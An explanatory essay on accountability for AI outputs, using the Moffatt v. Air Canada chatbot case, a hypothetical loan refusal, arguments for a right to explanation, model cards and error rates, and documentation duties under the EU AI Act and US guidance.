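# Records, explanations and accountability for AI outputs that people depend on

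## What does it mean to be answerable for an AI system's output?

Answerability is the duty to give an account of an output or a decision to someone with the right to question it. It is the central idea in artificial intelligence (AI) accountability, the area of law and practice concerned with what an AI system did, why, and who must answer for it. Organisations use these systems to help decide who gets a loan, what a scan shows, whether a benefit claim succeeds and what goes into a court filing. Most of the tools of AI accountability are older than computers, including written records, reasons for decisions, a responsible official and an appeal.

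A small Canadian case illustrates that duty. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline offered reduced bereavement fares. The site's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the reduction on 17 November and exchanged emails with the airline over the winter. In February 2023 a representative admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words". The representative said Air Canada had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot, but the airline still did not give Moffatt a refund.

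Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Press reports later attributed the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, but it is Rivers's paraphrase. He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02 within 14 days, which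 included $650.88 in damages, with the rest in interest and fees. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI incidents, reports that the airline said it would comply.

Air Canada had to answer first to its customer and then to a tribunal, and it ended up with a debt that a court could enforce. The case carries limited legal weight. A writer in the National Magazine, a Canadian legal periodical, remarked that the rules on AI and corporate liability probably won't be written in small claims court. The case is useful here because it shows every part of the accountability relationship.

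### The actor and the forum

Many writers on AI accountability use a model from the study of government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens wanted a definition narrow enough to test whether a given official or agency was accountable. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is the person or body to whom the actor owes an account, such as a court, a regulator or the person a decision affects. The actor must explain and justify what it did. The forum can question the actor and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences.

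Each element rules something out. A company that issues a press statement about its chatbot has informed the public, but no particular forum can question it. Scholars have disagreed over whether the last element, consequences, belongs in the definition. Bovens included it because the possibility of a sanction, even if nobody imposes one, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He preferred "consequences" to "sanctions" to avoid excluding bodies such as ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still obtain redress for people.

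Moffatt's two attempts show the difference. By email, Moffatt got an explanation and an admission but could not compel anything more. Before the tribunal, Air Canada's failure to produce evidence counted against it. The airline relied on its contract terms without producing them, so that defence failed. It also offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers accepted the figure of about $380 each way that Moffatt had obtained by telephone.

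The tribunal gave an account too, and readers can check it because Rivers set out each component of the fares. The sums contain two mistakes that readers could not have found from the total alone. The tickets add up to $1,640.36, not the $1,630.36 given in the decision, and the reduced outbound fare comes to $464.23, not $474.23. By Rivers's own method, Moffatt should have received $20 more.

Finding the right actor can be harder than it was here. Bovens used the term "the problem of many hands" for cases where so many people contribute to what an organisation does that an outsider cannot tell who did what. A forum can pursue the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, any member at random, or each individual in proportion to their contribution. The tribunal pursued the organisation as a whole and never asked who had built or configured the chatbot, an approach that spares the claimant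 an investigation. Bovens thought individual accountability was morally more adequate for punishment, but it requires someone to establish what each person did.

The chatbot could not have been held responsible in the airline's place. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that no AI system yet has legal personhood. Even a corporation, which the law treats as a person, acts through directors and officers who are themselves subject to the law. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the same test of information, discussion and sanction to AI and finds that too many current systems fail it. Chatbots can give reasons on request, which may or may not be true, but an order to pay $812.02 cannot be enforced against software. The Alan Turing Institute's *Accountability in AI*, a guide for people who run AI projects, concludes that a continuous chain of human responsibility must run from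 a system's first design to its eventual results.

Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of the bill behind that section, cites Air Canada as an attempt at this defence and reports no example of it succeeding. Business groups objected that the bill might also shut out legitimate evidence about what caused a harm. The statute now expressly preserves such evidence, along with evidence that someone else was partly at fault, so a company that uses an AI system can still argue that the company that built it was partly at fault.

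It is also sometimes unclear who counts as the user of a system. Friesen (2026), in *Who answers for an AI trade that goes wrong*, reports that FAIR Canada, an investor advocacy group, thinks brokerages should be answerable for AI activity on their platforms, including that of tools supplied by customers. On this view, whoever controls the platform is responsible, even if someone else chose the software.

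### Neighbouring ideas

People often use four other words as if they meant answerability. Transparency means that information about a system is available, whether or not anyone can demand more of it or act on it. Explainability is the ability to give understandable reasons for an output. Traceability is the ability to trace an output through records to the data, software version and human choices behind it. Liability is legal exposure to damages or a penalty, and a firm can incur it without explaining itself. Air Canada, for example, lost its case even though it told the tribunal nothing about what kind of system its chatbot was.

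Answerability is also milder than blame. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical account of AI systems that act on a person's behalf, puts the demand for an answer first. The responsible person can justify what happened by showing that nothing was wrong with it, or excuse it by conceding the fault and explaining why it should not count against them. They are exposed to blame only if neither works. This order matters in practice because an organisation that treats every question as an accusation has an incentive to keep poor records.

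"Answerability" has no settled meaning. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* uses it for only the first step of accountability, giving reasons, which comes before debate and consequences. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies of accountability for the language models behind modern chatbots, uses it for the whole relationship. The practices below concern a sense between these two, in which someone must give an account and someone else may question it. Whether consequences follow is a separate but important question.

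### A loan refused

A hypothetical loan application helps distinguish the roles. A software company builds a model that turns facts about a borrower into a credit score. A lender buys the model and sets a cutoff of 600 points, below which it refuses to lend.

| Applicant | Score | Against the cutoff of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical applicant | 640 | Above |
| High debt alone | 620 | Above |
| Missed payments alone | 610 | Above |
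| High debt and missed payments | 580 | Below |

Our applicant has both high debt and missed payments. She scores 580, and the lender refuses her. With either problem alone, she would have cleared the cutoff. High debt alone lowers her score by 20 points and missed payments alone lower it by 30, but together they lower it by 60, which is 10 more than the sum. The extra 10 points come from the combination, so it will be hard to tell her how much each factor counted.

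The software company is the developer, the organisation that builds the AI system or the model inside it. The lender is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. (The European Union's AI Act calls the developer a "provider" but also uses the term "deployer".) A loan officer at the lender sees the score before the letter goes out and can overrule it. The officer is the reviewer, the person who checks a system's output before or after it takes effect. The applicant is the affected person, the one the lender makes a decision about with the system's help. The lender's refusal is an adverse decision, one that denies, ends or worsens something the affected person sought or had.

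Suppose the applicant asks why the lender refused her. The developer can explain how the model arrives at 580, but only the lender can explain why the cutoff is 600, and only the loan officer knows why the score was allowed to stand. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, had the same difficulty assessing an AI recruitment tool for a municipality. They argue that a rejected candidate who asks "why" is asking about a whole process of criteria, competitors and decisions, of which the algorithm is only one part. They propose calling a system transparent to a person to the extent that it holds the information needed to answer the questions that person's role entitles them to ask. By this definition, the lender's system could be transparent to an auditor but opaque to the applicant, and a good explanation of the model would not be enough to fix that.

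### Five practices and the forums they serve

Besides the problem of many hands, Bovens saw a problem of many eyes. An actor usually answers to several forums that want different information and judge by different standards. A court asks whether the lender broke the law in one case, while a regulator may care about ten thousand cases and the applicant about her own. Five practices supply what these forums need, but none serves every forum well.

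System documentation records how developers built and tested a system and how they intended people to use it. For the loan model, it would cover the data behind the scores, the test results and the uses that the developer advises against. The forum it suits best is a regulator or an auditor, who examines the system as a whole. The lender's managers also need it when they decide whether to buy the system. The applicant would learn almost nothing from it about her refusal. Chaturvedi and colleagues add that such documents record what the makers intended, and that the system in use may have changed since.

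A log is a record, made as the system runs, of what it received, produced and did. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes logs, which are records from a system, from documentation, which is a record about it. Logs mainly serve courts, tribunals and investigators who have to reconstruct a single case. The applicant's log entry would hold the facts that went into her score, the version of the model, the score of 580 and what the loan officer then did. In Moffatt's case, the tribunal's record of the chatbot's reply was the customer's own screenshot. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reconstructing an event from reconstructing the state of the system at the time, including its instructions, its version and the material it had retrieved. The screenshot showed what the chatbot had replied, which was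 enough for the tribunal to decide whether the airline had been careless, but an engineer could not have used it to work out what to repair.

An explanation is a statement of why the system or the decision-maker reached a result. It most directly serves the affected person, who needs it to decide whether to accept the refusal, contest it, or change something and reapply. The Alan Turing Institute asks that people competent to give such explanations do so in plain language, with reasons that a listener without technical training can follow. The loan officer may also see an explanation, to help check the score.

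A named responsible person is someone the organisation designates in advance to answer for a system or for the decisions made with it. This gives a forum somebody to summon, whether that forum is the lender's board, a regulator or, in medicine and law, a disciplinary body. In Chaturvedi and colleagues' lending example, a named professional stays responsible for the decision even though a language model drafted the credit memo. The choice of person matters because a loan officer can answer for letting one score stand, but hardly for a cutoff that someone more senior chose.

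The last practice is a route to correction, which lets the affected person have a decision reviewed and, if it is wrong, changed. It might be an internal appeal at the lender, a complaint to an ombudsman or a claim in court. It gives her access to a forum with more power than she has, as the tribunal did for Moffatt after three months of emails had failed. Researchers have given this practice the least attention. When Chaturvedi and colleagues sorted 122 studies by the aspects of accountability each treated in substance, oversight and disclosure dominated, and enforcement and redress came last.

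## Why should people be owed records and explanations?

Keeping logs, writing explanations and hearing appeals all cost money, so a lender or a benefits agency can fairly ask why it owes them to anybody. Some philosophers and lawyers answer that it owes them to the person it decides about, as part of treating that person properly. Others defend these practices by their results, such as fewer mistakes and compensation for those that happen. If explanations never corrected anything, the argument from results would fail, but a person might still be entitled to know why the lender refused her a loan.

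### Acting for oneself within an institution

In 2009 Washington, D.C. began scoring its schoolteachers with a model called IMPACT and used the scores to help decide whom to dismiss. Teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it could not explain. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) starts from cases like this one and argues that people have a right to an explanation.

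On this account, a right limits what decision-makers may do. Anyone who proposes one must show that it protects an important and widely shared interest that is under threat, and that it does so better than the alternatives would. They must also show that nobody could reasonably reject the burdens it imposes.

Vredenburgh appeals to people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent your own interests to decision-makers and find your way through their rules. It includes having a say in the rules, planning ahead to meet them and challenging mistakes afterwards. This interest matters most in hierarchies that people cannot realistically avoid. Those at the top set the rules and have discretion in applying them, and someone who needs credit or benefits cannot simply walk away. If she cannot find out the rules, she cannot adjust her conduct or spot abuses. Vredenburgh concludes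 that exercising power over her in this way is unfair and illegitimate.

It may not be obvious that someone affected by a decision needs an explanation rather than some other kind of information. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skill service jobs, all of which involved personality tests, and got none of them. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest grade. This evidence was enough without an explanation because Behm's father was a retired lawyer, who suspected discrimination and complained to the US employment regulator. Vredenburgh argues that most applicants would not have known what the test was meant to measure or whether it measured it fairly. To contest a decision, people need to know the rule behind it and the main reasons for thinking that rule appropriate. To plan ahead, they need to know what generally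 brings about the result, such as what makes borrowers likely to repay.

Cost is the hardest of the three points. A full explanation of a complex model would baffle most people, a simple one might mislead them, and tailoring one to each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh proposes a high-level description of the rules, plus free help from experts such as caseworkers in using it.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated demands for repayment of welfare benefits, illustrates when knowing a general rule is enough to contest a decision. The scheme assumed that people earned their income evenly across the year. Suppose a seasonal worker earned A$26,000 in six months and claimed benefits for the other six, when she earned nothing. Spread over the year's 26 fortnights, her income comes to A$1,000 a fortnight, so she seems to have been earning while she claimed. Campaigners publicised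 the method, and Vredenburgh reports that people could then correct mistaken debts without knowing how the system had handled their own case. Knowing the method helps when the method is at fault, but if a clerk had mistyped the worker's income, she would have needed her own record.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, object that a general right of this kind is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Vredenburgh's version avoids some of these objections because it covers only high-stakes decisions in institutions people can't avoid, and requires more detail where a decision imposes a harm or withholds an entitlement. Its weak point is that Vredenburgh argues the free experts are affordable, partly because one expert can serve many people, but doesn't estimate the cost.

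### Power that people can contest

Lawyers reach a similar position through due process, the American constitutional principle that government may not take away life, liberty or property without a fair procedure. Its core requirements are notice of what the government intends and a chance to be heard. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Citron applied this principle to the software that US states had begun using to grant and end welfare benefits. She argues, roughly, that an agency that means to end someone's benefits must tell the recipient the grounds and let them contest those grounds before an impartial official. Recipients can contest only grounds they know. If the software keeps no record of the facts and rules it applied, the agency does not know the grounds and cannot state them, so it cannot give the recipient the hearing it owes.

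Programmers changed the rules of Colorado's benefits system when they turned them into code. The system held breast cancer patients to income and asset limits that federal and state law did not allow, and people seeking food stamps were asked whether they were beggars. Citron wanted, at minimum, an audit trail that logged the facts and the actual rules behind every small decision leading to the result. She also wanted hearing officers to state in detail how far they had relied on the computer, because they may trust it too readily. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) confirms that missing audit trails made these decisions hard to challenge.

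Courts decide how much procedure to give a person by weighing that person's interest and the likely gain in accuracy against the government's interests, including cost. Citron argues that this test goes wrong with software. Suppose an expert charges $40,000 to examine a program and finds a fault that has wrongly cost 1,000 families $500 each. In a hearing about one family, the court would compare $40,000 with $500 and refuse to pay for the expert. But the families lost $500,000 in total, and once a programmer fixes the fault, every later case benefits at almost no cost.

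The constitutional guarantee of due process binds governments, not private lenders. Citron and Pasquale argue in *The Scored Society* (2014) that due process principles should still shape the rules for private scoring. They propose that regulators should be able to test scoring systems, and that people should have a meaningful chance to challenge decisions based on scores that misclassify them.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) argues that records and stated reasons let judges oversee agencies whose expertise they lack, but that these requirements can become a burden as they pile up. Revising a single number in a US air-quality standard took three years and involved 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble. Few members of the public will read 200 pages, so a duty to explain can make government harder to understand.

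### Finding mistakes and paying for them

One argument for requiring records and explanations relies on their practical benefits, not on a theory of rights. Records help an organisation find its errors and learn from them. People who expect to answer for their work may take more care. When something goes wrong, a court can use the records to decide who should pay.

Organisations tend to notice the errors that hurt them. Citron's example is the US "No Fly" list. Officials may well study and fix the matching software if it lets a terrorist board a plane, but they probably won't if it flags a four-year-old as a possible terrorist. Correcting only one kind of error makes the system increasingly skewed, and complaints and appeals are a way to reveal the other kind.

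Much of this work requires records but no explanation of the system. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light, and the moon's colour and shape made the likely cause plain. Records of outcomes can also reveal discrimination. US regulators compare the rates at which an employer hires different groups and, as a rule of thumb, suspect discrimination when one group's rate is below 80 percent of another's. If a firm hires 50 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants, the women's rate is 60 percent of the men's. The firm must then justify its method, and for that it needs reasons. Records also aren't enough when a loan applicant accepts every fact the lender used but objects to how it reasoned from them, because she can't object to reasoning she doesn't know (Buijsman, 2026, *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*).

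Deterrence is the weakest part of this case. Administrative lawyers have long believed that officials decide better when they must write down their reasons, but officials might just write longer forms, and whoever signs them may get the blame. Liability is a stronger argument. A court dividing a loss between a developer and a deployer needs to know what each of them did. To find out, it needs logs and system documentation more than an account of how the model works.

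### The responsibility gap

Even when records show who did what, there may be nobody it would be fair to blame. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines make this unavoidable. We can justly hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose what to do. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The maker specifies how the machine will behave, and the user accepts responsibility by operating it as specified. If a candle in normal use burns the house down, we hold the user responsible, but if it explodes, we hold the maker responsible. A learning machine changes its own rules as it runs, so its maker can't predict what it will do. Its user often can't supervise it, because it works too fast or uses information the user lacks. Neither has enough control to be blamed justly.

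One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The lift learns by trial and error, so some failures are part of how it works, and no programmer made a mistake. Matthias thought society would not give up such machines and would have to find a way to deal with the responsibility gap.

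Looking at what people do control answers it in part. The maker chose to sell a lift that experiments on its passengers, even though it did not choose that half-hour wait. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the maker might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. Another of his examples weakens his case further. A program diagnoses lung cancer in places that have no experienced pathologist, and its designers have made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for a particular false alarm, but somebody decided how many were acceptable and can explain and defend that choice.

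Other replies accept that the gap exists but deny that it matters much. Matthias notes that insurance or taxes can cover a loss that was nobody's fault. A tribunal can also order a company to pay without finding any employee at fault, as happened to Air Canada. A hospital can answer for errors it is not to blame for by promising in advance to investigate and explain whatever its diagnostic program does, including what no one there could have foreseen. Buijsman reports that philosophers dispute whether responsibility is ever truly absent in these cases, but he thinks an opaque system makes it harder to give an account either way.

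These replies leave a fairly narrow gap over who deserves blame for individual errors that nobody could foresee. The gap is widest for machines that keep learning while in use. If a credit model stays fixed between updates, its developer and the lender can test it before using it, and they can answer for how well they tested it.

### Is accuracy enough?

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that medical AI should be judged by the same standard. Doctors have a duty to prevent harm to patients, and they can test whether a treatment works even when they don't know why it does. A less accurate system misses more disease and sends more people for needless tests. When causes are poorly understood, choosing such a system because it is easier to explain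 therefore harms patients for the sake of an understanding that medicine often lacks anyway.

This is a strong argument about diagnosis, but it applies poorly to lending. Nobody chose how a tumour grows, but the lender in our example chose a cutoff of 600 and can be expected to know why. A patient and doctor also usually both want an accurate diagnosis, whereas the applicant and the lender may want different things. Accuracy can't settle whether the lender was entitled to consider a given fact about the applicant.

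Buijsman challenges the argument on its own terms. He says the accuracy that matters is that of the final decision, which in high-stakes work a person usually makes after seeing the system's output. He cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5 percent of the time on their own and 53.9 percent of the time with advice from a system that was right 86 percent of the time. This was largely because they kept their first answer in 72 percent of the cases where the advice contradicted it. People who see only an output have little to judge it by, so they may reject good advice or accept bad advice. If they also saw the reasons for it, they might be able to tell good advice from bad.

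Buijsman acknowledges that the usual explanation techniques have shown little or no benefit in such experiments. He also grants that if an opaque system still leads to better decisions, the argument from outcomes favours using it. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues, however, that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate and help clinicians justify their decisions. In a 2025 review of the medical debate, Blackman drew a distinction that seems sensible, finding a compelling case against opaque systems that act on their own but not against every medical AI tool that lacks an explanation.

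### Do we ask more of machines than of people?

John Zerilli and colleagues argue that we expect fuller explanations from machines than from people. A loan officer cannot describe what happened in her brain when she refused an application, and she may be wrong about what swayed her, but we still accept the reasons she gives. If such reasons are good enough from a person, they say, we should not demand a complete account of a machine's inner workings.

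They are right about the inner workings, but the arguments from self-advocacy and due process don't depend on them. Vredenburgh's example of an opaque institution is the court in Kafka's *The Trial*, which is run by people, and she applies the same right to human bureaucracies. There is also reason to be somewhat stricter with software, because a bad rule in a program affects everyone the program scores, while a loan officer's bad habit affects only the people she deals with.

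Scott Robbins argued in 2019 that whether an explanation is owed should depend on the decision, not the technology used to make it. Refusing someone a loan calls for reasons whether a model or a manager did it, and many harmless uses of AI call for none. Robbins also argued that an explanation is useful only if we already know which considerations are acceptable, and that if we know this, we could write ordinary rules instead of using machine learning. This second argument seems overstated. A lender may know that debt and missed payments are acceptable grounds for refusal without knowing how much each should count, or that the two together are worse than their sum. A model can learn these things from data.

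The focus on decisions suggests a practical way to use opaque systems without involving them in the step that someone will have to explain. Buijsman describes an insurer whose software automatically pays claims that score high enough. The rest go to employees, who decide without advice from the system, so every rejected claimant can get reasons from the person who rejected the claim. In another case, software suggests which tests to run on a patient who may have sepsis, and doctors make the diagnosis from the results. Neither arrangement explains everything. For example, the insurer's employee can say why she rejected a claim, but not why the software didn't approve it.

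### Which argument supports which practice

An organisation that accepts one of these arguments has not thereby accepted all five practices.

| Reason for giving an account | Practices it supports | Must the affected person get an explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| People need to act for themselves | Explanation of the rules, free help, appeal | Yes, even if the decision was right |
| Power must be open to contest | Notice with reasons, log, hearing | Yes, in time to contest the decision |
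| Organisations should find and learn from errors | Log, test records, complaints | Usually not |
| The prospect of questions makes people careful | Named person, log of what the reviewer did | No |
| Someone should pay for harm | Log, system documentation, named person | Not for its own sake |
| Reviewers need to judge an output | Explanation to the reviewer | No |

Suppose a lender's software drops a digit from some applicants' incomes. An engineer can find the fault in the log and fix it without explaining anything to the applicants. If people are owed records and explanations because these lead to better results, the lender may also have to reconsider the applicants it has already refused, but it could do that without telling them how the model works.

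Suppose the lender made no mistake in refusing our applicant, so she has no error to correct and nobody to sue. Vredenburgh would still have the lender tell her the rule and the reasons for it, so that she can plan her next application. In *Explanation and Agency*, Jongepier and Keymolen (2022) base the right on a more general moral right to an explanation when others make choices that significantly affect us and that we do not understand. They apply it to automated decisions that significantly affect a person's ability to deliberate about what to do. If the refusal upset her plans enough to do that, the lender would owe her an explanation even if she never meant to borrow again.

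## What should be written down about a system before people rely on it?

The developer of a credit model knows things about it that a lender, without being told, could learn only by making mistakes with real applicants. System documentation passes that knowledge on before the lender uses the model, but different kinds of documents have different authors and readers. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, ask whom an AI company's disclosures are for and what decisions they might inform. Some of the documents below lack either a clear audience or a clear use in decisions.

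### Who writes what

A datasheet describes a dataset. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018, borrowing the idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply a sheet on how each component performs under test. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists the usual topics, such as what the dataset contains, how people collected and processed it, and why they use it. For the credit model, a datasheet might reveal that everyone in the training data had received a loan. The model would then have learned nothing about how refused applicants would have repaid, and tests on more data from the same source would not reveal the gap.

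A model card is a short document that describes a trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a card of one or two pages with nine sections. The first sections give the model's details, such as its version, and its intended use. The next cover the factors that may affect performance, how performance is measured, the test data, the training data and the results. The last two cover ethical considerations and caveats. Developers had been releasing models with very little of this information, so biases came to light only when the people they affected spoke up. For example, Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, discovered that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face.

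Companies that build large general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, usually publish a document called a system card with each new model. It describes the model and its safeguards, and reports tests of dangerous abilities such as helping with cyberattacks. These models have thousands of possible uses, so a lender would learn little from a system card about how well the model judges borrowers.

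The deployer usually writes the impact assessment, which covers one use of a system in one setting. Under the EU's AI Act, public bodies and private firms that provide public services will have to assess how a high-risk system affects people's fundamental rights. So will firms that use one for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, they must do this before first use and keep the assessment up to date. It has to cover how they will use the system and how often, whom it will affect, the specific risks, who will oversee it and what happens if one of those risks occurs. Our lender would have to write one, and it might reveal a problem that no model card could, such as a loan officer having three hundred scores to check in a day.

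A public register lets outsiders find out that a system exists. The AI Act sets up an EU database of high-risk systems. Steptoe, another law firm, notes that developers must register a system even if they claim one of the Act's exemptions from high-risk status, though they can now give less information about it. Caputo reports that the US government's public inventory of its own AI uses lists 3,611 uses, of which 445 count as "high-impact". An inventory entry has too little detail to support a court's review of a decision, so Caputo proposes that agencies also keep a "Model and System Dossier" on the purpose, testing, monitoring and versions of each system behind an official action. He also wants a standard for deciding when a software update changes the rule the software applies, because the agency would then owe the public a new procedure.

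### Reading the error rates

Mitchell and colleagues filled in a card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. The intended uses they listed included adding cartoon smiles to pictures, describing photos to blind people, and finding smiling photos automatically, particularly for younger audiences. They ruled out using the model to detect emotions, because the people who labelled the training photos had judged only whether a face looked like it was smiling, not how the person felt. This entry is good because it gives the reason for the restriction, so a shop that wanted to measure whether its customers were happy could see why the model would not work.

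The results section gives four error rates, broken down by age and gender. The rates are easy to confuse, so here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the developers test the detector on 1,000 photos of younger women and 1,000 of older men, and the older men smile less often.

| | Younger women | Older men |
|---|---|---|
| Photos with a smile | 500 | 300 |
| Smiles the detector finds | 450 | 270 |
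| Smiles it misses | 50 | 30 |
| Unsmiling faces it marks as smiling | 30 | 42 |
| False negative rate (missed smiles ÷ all smiles) | 10% | 10% |
| False positive rate (false alarms ÷ all unsmiling faces) | 6% | 6% |
| False discovery rate (false alarms ÷ all faces marked as smiling) | 6% | 13% |

The first two rates are the same for both groups. But when the detector marks an older man as smiling, it is wrong about twice as often as for the other group, because fewer of the older men are actually smiling. A developer who reported only the first two rates could truthfully claim that the model treats both groups alike. (The fourth rate, the false omission rate, is the share of faces marked as unsmiling that are smiling.)

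The real card showed a similar problem. The false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for other groups, and the model missed more smiles among men as a whole. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the model might not suit a diverse audience and that further training on pictures of older men could help. They recommend that developers publish all the error rates and explain which they gave priority, since people disagree about which errors matter. Someone running a surveillance system wants it to miss few suspects, while the people under surveillance want few false alarms. An applicant who would have repaid a loan cares about wrongful refusals, while the lender may care more about borrowers who default.

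A system's results could look acceptable for men and for older people separately but be poor for older men. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a 1976 lawsuit by Emma DeGraffenreid and others, who said General Motors discriminated against Black women. The court reasoned that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work, but the women hired as secretaries were white and the Black people hired for factory work were men.

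Error rates also depend on the cutoff. The smile results are for a cutoff of 0.5, where all the error rates fell between 4 and 14 percent. Our lender chose its own cutoff of 600 points, so it could not learn how many good borrowers it will refuse from the developer's figures for a different cutoff. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving digital cards a slider that shows the results at different cutoffs.

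Even this card has large gaps, most of which Mitchell and colleagues point out. The test photos were of celebrities, strangers had guessed each person's age and gender from the pictures, and there were no results by skin type. Cards also go out of date. Mitchell and colleagues made a second card for a model that scores how toxic a comment is. The model's first version did badly on comments containing words like "gay" and "lesbian", and its makers had greatly reduced the problem by the fifth, so a card for one version would have misled users of the other. They concede that a card's accuracy depends on its writer's integrity, and they doubt that standards could soon prevent misleading cards.

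### What the AI Act will require

The AI Act makes much of this a legal requirement for high-risk systems, which include those that score people's credit or screen job applicants. Article 11, as amended, requires a developer to draw up technical documentation before putting such a system on the market and to keep it up to date (European Commission, *Article 11*). Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

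The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires documentation that goes well beyond a model card. The developer must describe the system's general logic, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, what the system optimises for, and any trade-offs. Where relevant, the developer must also supply datasheets on the training data's source, selection, labelling and cleaning. The documentation must explain why the performance measures suit the system and include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The annex also covers accuracy for specific groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes, human oversight and changes over the system's life.

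This file is for national authorities and notified bodies (organisations that check whether products comply with EU law). Deployers get a different document, the instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires these instructions to include the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, the circumstances that could make it dangerous or less accurate, the oversight it needs and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret its logs. The information must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", and deployers must be able to understand it.

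The instructions have to report performance for particular groups only "when appropriate", but the corresponding entry in Annex IV has no such qualification. A developer might therefore show a regulator that its model makes more errors about young borrowers and decide that the lender does not need to know. Yet the lender has to describe the risks faced by the people it scores, who receive neither document, and it could hardly do that well without the figures.

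None of these duties applies yet. The Act originally set them to begin in August 2026 for uses such as lending and hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

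The delay will also have effects after those dates. A system already on the market when the duties begin falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. A developer that sells a credit model in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design may never have to write the technical documentation. For systems intended for public authorities, however, developers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

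A second difficulty is that developers often build on another company's model and may not have the information that Annex IV requires them to record. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a hypothetical system that uses another company's language model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. The firm that builds the system has to prove that it complies, but the model's supplier holds much of the evidence. If the supplier doesn't share it, the deployer can't oversee the system properly either. Punzi and colleagues offer a checklist of questions that helps a firm find out what information it is missing, but a supplier may still refuse to answer them.

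The amended Act gives such firms some leverage. A supplier must agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide, and can be fined for failing to do so. A company that turns someone else's system into a high-risk one can also demand documentation and an account of the known ways the system fails. But the original developer is exempt from this second duty if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. I expect many developers to add that sentence to their terms of use, since it takes much less work than preparing a technical file.

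Technical standards should eventually make compliance more routine. In August 2026 the Estonian standards body EVS announced *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026), which it called the first harmonised European standard for the Act. The standard covers how a developer manages quality across its whole operation. Others, such as those for risk management and logging, are still to come.

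### American clinics and banks

In the US, whether clinical software is regulated as a medical device depends partly on its documentation. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software that makes recommendations to a doctor can avoid such regulation if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so need not rely mainly on the software. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance therefore advises developers to describe the software's purpose, its logic and the data behind it in plain language. A separate 2024 federal rule required makers of certified health record systems to give clinicians access to 31 kinds of information about predictive tools, including how developers had tested them. In December 2025 the health department proposed dropping these requirements, which it called "model cards".

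In 2011, bank supervisors issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, that advised banks to keep an inventory of their models and to document each one well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it works, what it assumes and where it fails. That is a useful test for any of these documents, because the person who built a model may have left by the time it goes wrong. The 2026 revision, SR 26-2, reportedly excludes generative AI. If so, it would cover a bank's credit-scoring model but not a chatbot that summarises the applicant's file for the loan officer.

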